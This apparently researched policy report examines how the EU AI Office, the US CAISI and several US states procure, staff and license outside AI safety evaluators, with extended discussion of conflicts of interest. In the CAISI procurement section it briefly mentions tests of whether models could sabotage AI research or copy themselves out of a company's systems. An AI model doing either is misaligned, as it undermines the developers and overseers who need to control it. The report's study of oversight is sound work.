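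The Commission's standard service contract also requires contractors to prevent conflicts, report any that arise and act to correct them. The Commission can demand further steps if it is not satisfied. Contractors must keep confidential information secret and may use it only to carry out the contract. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code.

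A tender can add its own conditions, but the notice for this one describes only the tasks. The same department's *Tender Specifications* (European Commission) for a contract that year to build chatbots that explain EU digital law included a form on which bidders declared that they had no conflicts of interest. A general declaration may be enough for a chatbot, but for safety evaluation the Commission would need to know which developers each bidder works for, who pays for that work and which staff would see the private tests.

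Conflicts of interest could also weaken the Commission's case in court. A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel or change it. If the evidence came from a firm that also worked for a competitor, the developer could easily argue that the test was biased. The UK institute faces less of this risk because it cannot fine anyone.

The AI Office is developing separate standards for evaluators that developers hire themselves. It wants these evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. They supported the general idea but raised some concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose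 AI models* (2026). The Commission did not intend the workshop to cover requirements for its scientific panel or the independent experts it appoints, but it could use similar scores to compare its own contractors.

In January 2027 the AI Office will hold another workshop, on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asks what access these evaluators should have, when a developer may redact their findings and whether a regulator should grade them. It also suggests cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators between jobs. The Commission particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations, which is sensible because few others know how the evaluations work. But this could give SecureBio a chance to shape the rules for its own business. The AI Office plans to combine the proposals into one document for participants to discuss,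 which should limit the influence of any single organisation.

### The cost of a slow purchase

About nine months passed between the spring notice and the first announcements of winners in February 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks models succeed at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double more than twice during such a delay.

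At that rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double 2.5 times in nine months, growing by a factor of about 5.7 (2 to the power of 2.5). If models could complete one-hour tasks when the Commission published the spring notice, they could complete tasks of more than five and a half hours by the time it had contractors. A test that seemed hard in the spring might have been too easy by the following February.

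The increase is smaller, about 3.7 times, if counted from the call for bids on 10 July, because FAR.AI's announcement came a little under seven months (1.9 doublings) later. Both calculations are only illustrative. METR measured mostly software tasks, and progress in biology or manipulation may be faster or slower. Some contractors also started before the public announcements, as Technopolis did in January.

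The UK institute bought services faster. Faculty began its third contract eight weeks after the deadline for bids, while Technopolis began at least 18 weeks after the EU's deadline. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was awarding six much larger packages of work. The Commission also reduced the harm from delay by buying three years of services instead of a fixed set of tests. If a new model makes a test obsolete, the AI Office can ask for a harder one, as long as the budget lasts.

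### The AI Office's own capacity

The European Commission says the AI Office employs more than 125 people, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting AI in Europe. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a total of 140, with 40 working on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the AI Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety, have 71 staff between them.

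The Commission's main published plan to expand its evaluation capacity by 2027 is to hire more staff, and it expects to recruit about 40 contract staff for enforcement that year, if the budget allows. Only some will test models, because the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also lists jobs for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The technology specialists will develop and run evaluations, and the operations staff may manage contracts, so both groups could help supervise outside evaluators.

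The terms of employment may put off some specialists. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass the EU's selection tests. Their first contract lasts one year, and they can stay for at most six years. The UK institute has looser rules on nationality and recruitment.

Forty recruits would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 people if nobody left. Pour Demain, a policy think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena, but this would be difficult with the present staff.

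The AI Office can also turn to a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and sought experts in general-purpose models. Members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. If they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, which may lead to an evaluation.

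Panel members must be independent of AI providers, so they would be well placed to review the contractors' tests and thresholds. But they are advisers and cannot replace staff who work with the contractors every week. The contracts run until about the end of 2028, so the people hired in 2027 could still supervise much of the work, although the contractors will have designed the first tests by then.

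## The consultancies hired to help draft the EU code for AI models

The AI Office's €9 million tender pays for safety evaluations. The European Commission also hired outside firms to help prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains rules that evaluations apply. This created a conflict of interest that American contract lawyers call "biased ground rules", though in a broader sense than theirs, because the firms could have gained without winning another contract. They or their owners earned money from helping businesses use AI.

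The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its list of systemic risks is the most important part for safety evaluation, because it determines which risks developers have to test for. If a risk is missing from the list, developers have less reason to look for it.

### What the consultancies and the experts did

Early reports said consultants would have a leading role. In *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in July that consultants would manage the drafting process. Meer's opinion article *Dilemmas around artificial intelligence codes in Europe* predicted that consulting firms would write the code itself, while the AI Office approved their agendas and methods.

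In September 2024 the Commission assigned thirteen experts to write the code. They were selected for their expertise, experience and independence, and led four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts revised the text after plenary sessions, workshops and written comments. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (July 2025), the Commission announced the final version and credited it to the thirteen experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

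Wavestone, a French firm, led the group that supported this process. The group included Intellera, an Italian consultancy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives the fullest account of their work. According to people who had dealt with the consultants, they managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. The consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting.

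The contract and the consultants' own reports would be better evidence than anonymous accounts. In December 2025 a researcher used the public request website AsktheEU to ask the Commission for documents describing Wavestone's and Intellera's tasks. The Commission missed its extended deadline, then asked him in February 2026 to narrow his request to 15 documents. He objected that this limit had no specific basis in EU law, and asked for documents including the contract, the progress reports and the final report. The Commission later sent him three batches of files.

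### The complaint of June 2025

On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules for general-purpose AI and that the Commission should reject any consultancy with such an interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The table combines the complaint with the findings of the April investigation.

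| Organisation | Ties to developers | Reply to the campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024. It also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. | Declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts |
| Intellera | Its owner, Accenture, sells generative AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. | None |
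| CEPS | Its corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. | None |

Wavestone's Copilot business is the clearest of these interests. Strict rules for the models behind Copilot could raise its price or delay new features in Europe, which would leave Wavestone with less installation work. An earlier press report said that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. That could be literally true, since the clients may have been the French companies that bought Copilot, with Microsoft as a partner. To learn of this interest, the Commission would have needed to ask about partners as well as clients.

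However, Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules create more demand for such advice. The firm therefore stood to gain from either a weak code or a demanding one, and it is hard to say which would have benefited it more.

The Commission hired the consultants under a framework contract from 2022, in which firms compete for a general category of work and the buyer then orders specific jobs from the winners. Accenture, which later bought Faculty, acquired Intellera in April 2024. A check of Intellera for conflicts of interest in 2022 could not have covered Accenture's partnerships, so the Commission needed to check again when it ordered the work on the code.

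CEPS had a weaker link to technology companies, five of which were corporate members. Corporate members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, so the five together would have contributed between €75,000 and €150,000 a year. In return, they got access to CEPS's task forces on EU policy and a say in its research priorities.

The complaint relied partly on the Commission's tender, which said the organisations involved "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that might harm their performance. The framework contract also contained the Commission's usual duty to prevent conflicts. When the Commission requested bids for the work on the code, it asked the firms whether they had any conflicts of interest. Neither the Commission nor the firms have published the answers.

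These clauses do not prohibit every link with a developer. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaigners that the Commission had wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement might be a political and democratic problem even if it was legal. The important facts, in his view, were whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had accepted their word or made its own checks.

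The Commission had not answered the campaigners' questions by the time they published their report in April. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, according to the campaigners, it also ignored their follow-up questions. The Commission's public reply addressed a different criticism in the report, that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than other participants, but not the consultancies' business with Microsoft and other developers. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part, Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

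### What the Ombudsman did

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint or announced an inquiry. In 2026 she listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the consultancies.

Two of the three are easy to confuse with this complaint. One began with a separate complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about technical standards for AI. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* covers that complaint. The other came from a member of the European Parliament who objected to the code's rules on reporting energy use.

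Anjinho has been willing to look at conflicts of interest in AI policy. In September 2026 she opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of AI envoy, after Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and other groups raised concerns (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). She may have declined to take up the consultancy complaint, or dealt with it without publishing the result.

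### The EU's rules on conflicting interests

The framework contract dates from the time of the 2018 Financial Regulation, which required the Commission to check bidders for conflicts of interest but gave officials little help in recognising one. Its examples were simple: a company should not evaluate a project it took part in, and an auditor should not audit accounts it has already certified. EU judges had also ruled that the Commission could exclude a bidder only for a real conflict, not a hypothetical one.

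The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024) replaced that law in September 2024. Under it, a firm has professional conflicting interests if its past or current work affects, or risks affecting, its capacity to perform a contract in "an independent, impartial and objective manner". Officials must reject a bidder if such interests may harm the performance of the contract. Bidders must declare whether they have such interests and report any change without delay. A takeover like Accenture's purchase of Intellera would therefore require a new declaration if it created a conflict.

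### The BlackRock decision of 2020

The new definition followed criticism of the Commission's March 2020 contract with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock was to study how the EU could build environmental, social and governance goals into its banking rules. It managed large investments in banks and fossil fuel companies, which such rules could affect. Nine bidders competed, and BlackRock offered to do the work for €280,000, about half the Commission's estimate of €550,000.

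The Commission defended the award by saying that the study was largely technical, that BlackRock had very little discretion in presenting its findings, and that the study would be one of many sources for future policy. BlackRock had also promised to separate the project from its investment business with an information barrier (controls on who could see what).

Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, found this defence inadequate. She reasoned that a technical study could still influence policy, and that even limited discretion in summarising evidence could let a firm's preferences affect the study (European Ombudsman, 2020). An information barrier might keep documents from BlackRock's investment managers, but the staff writing the study would still know what would benefit their employer.

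O'Reilly accepted that any bidder might want to impress the Commission and win more work, but she distinguished this from a financial interest in the market the policy would affect. BlackRock's low price should also have prompted harder questions. Officials had asked whether BlackRock received state aid and obeyed labour laws, but not explored whether it was accepting a low fee in exchange for influence and an inside view of policymaking.

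The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" in awarding the contract to BlackRock, but she did not find maladministration because the rules were too vague to help officials with such a case. She suggested clearer guidance and a possible change to the Financial Regulation. Marsh and Gillespie (2020) pointed out in *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor* that her decision could not force the Commission to cancel the contract. Green members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission cancel it anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

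O'Reilly's reasoning applies to the AI code because the consultants reportedly summarised comments for the people drafting it. But BlackRock had a stronger interest than the consultancies, since new banking rules could directly affect its investments. It also had more control because it wrote the study itself, whereas Wavestone and Intellera supported thirteen experts who could go back to the original comments.

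### The merger study that the Commission ended

In a later case the Commission went further than the Ombudsman had asked. In February 2022 it hired a consultancy specialising in competition law to check whether its past merger decisions had correctly predicted how markets would develop, for example whether new competitors would enter. But the consultancy had also worked for multinational companies that needed the Commission's approval for mergers and had an interest in any change of policy.

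At first the Commission said it had put safeguards in place. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 28 June 2023, and the Commission ended the contract from 28 August because people might perceive the study as biased. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023) closed the case that November without ruling on the award of the contract.

The Commission thus treated the appearance of bias as enough reason to end a contract, without evidence that the consultancy had distorted anything. By that standard, it should at least have explained publicly why it let Wavestone work on the code while the firm was receiving an award from Microsoft. It could have argued that the code's credibility depended on the thirteen experts, whereas a study's credibility depends on the firm that writes it.

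The Commission had also improved its internal guidance in August 2022, nearly two years before reports of the consultants' role in the code. The new guidance defined conflicting professional interests, let officials ask particular bidders for more information and required them to assess whether a bidder's safeguards were adequate. O'Reilly welcomed the changes but warned that they would work only if officials examined bids critically.

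Such disputes continued in July 2026, when Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and others complained about the Commission's hydrogen policy contracts with the consultancy Guidehouse, according to *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

### How much influence the consultancies could have had

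Summaries were probably the consultancies' best opportunity to influence the code. The correspondence on AsktheEU lists about 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts and 427 responses to an earlier consultation. The thirteen experts would have struggled to read them all closely. If a summary presented a common demand for outside testing as the view of a few campaigners, the experts might have given that demand too little weight without realising.

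Collecting questions for meetings gave the consultants another chance to influence the process. In the large online meetings, participants could not speak or post comments freely. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that controversial questions were sometimes avoided, but they did not blame the consultants.

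The experts controlled the wording, though, and hundreds of participants could read each draft and object if a point had disappeared. Nobody has publicly identified a passage that the consultancies changed.

Developers could make their case directly to the chairs of the working groups in separate workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The second draft had required developers to check for it, but the third moved it to the optional list. A biased consultant might have wanted this change, but the companies' own lobbying is a much more likely cause.

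Any bias in the final text would have been hard to correct, whoever introduced it. According to the European Ombudsman, when the member of Parliament complained about energy reporting, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and did not see amending it as part of its role.

The consultancies could also have profited without changing the code's text. They saw participants' comments and helped prepare meetings, so they would have learned how the AI Office understood the rules. Wavestone could use that knowledge to sell compliance advice, a case of unequal access to information. O'Reilly had raised a similar concern about the insights and contacts BlackRock would gain.

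The Commission could test for bias in the drafting by comparing a sample of the consultants' summaries with the original comments. If the summaries consistently softened criticism of Microsoft or Accenture's other partners, that would be evidence that the process was distorted, even if the experts had ignored the summaries.

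## The United States: a small federal centre and laws that license private evaluators

CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand access to a model or fine a developer, and it has much less money than the UK institute. Several states have passed laws under which private organisations would check AI systems.

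By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Contracts and bills from before the change use the older name.

### Staff, budget and leadership

CAISI had about $15 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, $10 million came from Congress and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, gives a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. This presumably leaves out the loan.

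CAISI had less than a third of the UK institute's staff in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK institute employs about 200 people, so CAISI probably had fewer than 70. They include some well-regarded researchers, such as Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI does some testing itself, including manual and automated red teaming of AI agents, according to NIST.

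IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic tests and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. About $7 million of the larger sum would go to contracts and grants. The president requested $27 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

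CAISI has no permanent director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

The White House has also taken more control of CAISI's staff. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the change could lead to findings being softened or suppressed to please the technology industry, while others argued that it could bring CAISI more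 influence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but said that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

CAISI's official duties are already in tension. It assesses whether AI systems threaten national security, but it is also industry's main contact in government and has to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A public tester can therefore have reasons to be lenient with developers even if it never hires a contractor.

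### Agreements with developers and published tests

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

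The public sees little of this work. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported order. NIST lists a later publication about GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, so the halt was either incomplete or temporary. The other recent tests on the list also include Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Outsiders therefore know more about CAISI's view of foreign models than of the American ones it tests before release.

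The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. CAISI has been more open about methods. According to NIST, it is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies.

CAISI's findings also have limited influence inside government. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department restricted them, but Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision.

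### What CAISI buys

CAISI's largest known purchase of evaluations is an arrangement for chemical and biological tests, which NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced in August 2025. The five suppliers are Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each has a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for later orders but does not oblige the government to place any. The agreements last one year and can be extended four times, by a year each time, and total orders cannot exceed $3 million.

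That ceiling averages $600,000 a year over five years for all the suppliers together. The UK institute agreed to pay Deloitte more than that, £950,000, for one chemistry and biology contract.

CAISI held an open competition. NIST told bidders that the requirement was new and had no existing contractor, so no firm had a head start like the one Faculty had in January 2024.

The suppliers chosen through open competition still had ties to developers. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models. Signature Science launched an AI safety consulting service in 2023 in response to demand from government agencies and AI developers, according to IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. It did not name any developer as a client.

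CAISI has looked for suppliers in two other areas. In March 2025 NIST sought firms to build tests of how well models write software and carry out AI research, including whether the models could sabotage the work or copy themselves out of a company's systems (NIST, 2025). Firms had ten days to reply. *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* (Hansen) reports that in early 2026 NIST sought companies to host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A hosting company could see CAISI's secret questions as they passed through its servers, so NIST specified that suppliers should not keep the data. It is unclear whether either search led to a contract.

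National laboratories contribute expertise in nuclear and other weapons that few private firms can match. The Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories were among the members of the taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons-related threats with other agencies, which would let it hire fewer specialists.

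CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but cannot pay the partner. CAISI itself provides expertise to other agencies. It helps the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, evaluate AI for federal use, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

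### Work that an agency cannot contract out

The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, under an order President Trump issued in April 2025. Agencies have been using shorter interim texts while the permanent rules are being written. The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions does not depend only on the regulation's wording, because a 1998 statute, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act, defines those functions.

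Under the Act, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Examples include using discretion to apply government authority and making value judgements in government decisions. Gathering information and giving officials advice normally fall outside the definition.

Suppose CAISI hires a biosecurity firm to test an unreleased model, and the model's developer also pays the firm for safety testing. The firm could write questions, run the model and score its answers, because these tasks are information gathering. It could also recommend a threshold above which the model would be too dangerous to release. But officials would have to choose any threshold the government acted on, because that choice is a value judgement. Only officials could decide to restrict the model's export.

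Guidance from the White House's procurement policy office in 2011 lets contractors use some discretion if government policy limits their choices and officials oversee or approve the results. It also tells agencies to pay special attention to work closely associated with government decisions, and to keep enough staff to stay in control of functions critical to their mission.

In the example, the firm might report that the model gives beginners little help with a virus, and a CAISI official might approve the report. This would formally comply with the ban. But if nobody at CAISI could tell whether the firm had chosen a suitable stand-in for the virus, the firm would in effect have made the judgement. The ban therefore gives limited protection to an agency with too few specialists.

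### Conflicts of interest in a testing contract

The regulation also requires the contracting officer, who signs for the government, to look for significant potential organisational conflicts of interest before awarding a contract, and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate them. This is stricter than the optional British check that applied to Faculty. A 2022 statute requires the regulation to define such conflicts and give examples, so the rewrite can shorten the rules but should still cover the subject.

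The biosecurity firm's main problem is impaired objectivity, since a harsh report might cost it the developer's business. CAISI would have several options:

- It could exclude the firm from the contract.
- It could give this model to another supplier and use the firm for models from companies that are not its clients. The agreements with five suppliers make this fairly easy.
- It could have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests.
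- A senior official could waive the rule in writing, if applying it would not be in the government's interest.

A firewall between the team working for the government and the team working for the developer would not be enough. The Government Accountability Office has held that a firewall does little about impaired objectivity, because the whole firm still benefits from pleasing its client. A firewall is more useful against unequal access to information, since it could help keep secrets the firm learned about another developer while testing for CAISI from reaching its commercial staff. The traditional rules also require a contractor in that position to sign an agreement with the other company to protect its information.

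Biased ground rules would become an issue if the firm helped CAISI write the requirements for a later contract. The traditional remedy, with some exceptions, is to bar the firm from supplying what it specified.

Competitors do much of the enforcement, since a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office but a member of the public generally cannot. Agencies do not routinely publish their plans for mitigating conflicts. None of these duties applies when a developer hires the evaluator, because there is no federal contract.

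### State laws on private evaluators

Some American lawmakers want to regulate the evaluators that developers hire. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the state and federal measures as they stood in October 2026.

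California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. An organisation that wants to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations need the designation by 2028, but the law does not require developers to use an IVO. Under a companion law, AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

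Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier developers, but they do not need a licence. If a developer pays for its own audit, the auditor depends on it for that fee, so "financially independent" presumably refers to shareholdings and other business.

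Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer and to prefer a lenient evaluator. If an IVO wrongly passed a dangerous system, its certificate could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

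Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs and withdraw a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### The federal proposals and the White House accord

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but, as Transformer notes, would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI. It would also override some state AI laws, which turned most Democrats against it. It was still a draft in October.

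The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. The Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Congress has not passed the bill.

A third bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but would not license evaluators. The House science committee considered it in late June. Supporters wanted more money for CAISI, but a House rule blocked amendments that would raise the funding above $20 million.

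The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

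Developers now choose and pay most of their outside evaluators, and they would probably continue to under any measure that did not give those tasks to someone else. Several entries in the table are based on this assumption.

| Measure | Who chooses and who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Probably the developer for both, if it wants an evaluation | Unclear | Probably the Government Operations Agency |
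| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Probably the developer for both | Unclear | Nobody, as there is no licence |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, pilot) | Probably the company for both, from up to five approved IVOs | The company, and a court if the company relies on them | Probably the Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably the developer for both, from licensed IVOs | Unclear | Probably CAISI |
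| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Probably the developer for both, from licensed IVOs | Unclear | Probably the Commerce Department |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer chooses and probably pays | Unclear | Nobody, as there is no licence |

A state or federal agency may therefore decide who is allowed to evaluate, but the developer would still choose which approved evaluator to hire.

### The case for licensing

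Supporters of licensing argue that private evaluators can move faster than government. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. CAISI took at least 11 weeks to choose its suppliers of chemical and biological tests, from a notice in late May 2025 to the award in August. A developer can hire a licensed evaluator without waiting for a public tender.

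The frequency of audits is a problem as well as the speed of hiring. Two or three models could appear between the twice-yearly audits in the federal proposals, and the findings on one model may not hold for the next. Such audits would be better at checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures than at detecting a new danger before release.

A stronger argument is that CAISI has too few people to test every important model, let alone the many products that businesses build on those models. Fees from industry could pay for far more testing than $15 million a year from the federal government.

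Private bodies can also pay more for expertise. IFP based its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and said CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more. An IVO is not bound by that scale. It can also specialise, for example in medical AI, while a small public team has to cover everything.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued more broadly for what they call regulatory markets, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, who compete to find better ways of achieving them. Anthropic would be among the companies buying the regulators' services, so Clark has an interest in how the system works. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, says that 67 per cent of Americans it surveyed had a positive impression of the idea, though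 few of them are likely to have known much about IVOs beforehand.

Outside evaluation also has support that does not depend on a licensing system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action for good-faith testing, but took no position on any particular bill.

### The case against licensing

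Critics worry most that evaluators will compete to please developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that providers who want repeat business have a reason to present results favourably instead of accurately. The usual cautionary example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies, which like IVOs had a government designation, gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

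Supporters can reply that the threat of losing a licence would deter evaluators from being lenient. Whether it would depends on the licensing agency's ability to recognise a bad evaluation. If an IVO reported that a model could not help with a cyber attack, the agency would need people who could repeat the test or find any flaws in the method.

CAISI has some technical experts, but it has a small budget and no permanent director. It might have to license evaluators, inspect their work and keep testing models with little more money than it has now. The state agencies may have even less technical knowledge. California's Government Operations Agency oversees state administration, and Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection licenses trades and professions. They know how to run a registration or licensing system, but judging an evaluation of a frontier model requires different skills.

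Political pressure on the licensing agency is another danger. The administration removed a CAISI director partly because of his former employer, and it could also press CAISI to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that the administration disliked. The Great American AI Act would also make evaluators less accountable by giving them immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators might be more willing to publish bad news if developers could not sue them, but immunity would also protect careless evaluators.

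Evaluators may share developers' assumptions even when they have no financial reason to. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. They warn of a "monoculture" in which everyone looks for the same risks, and a licence would not prevent that.

Kalkar and colleagues accept the idea of IVOs but object to the focus on frontier developers and catastrophes. They want evaluators to check everyday uses too, such as screening job applicants. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from a wider market. The gap they describe is still real, because a model can pass a test for biological weapons and treat job applicants unfairly.

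Respondents to a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones thought IVOs were useful mainly where the possible harm was severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate. They rated combining IVOs with other checks at least as highly as using IVOs alone.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. This would require a law making companies contribute to a common fund, an arrangement Anthropic has said it would prefer.

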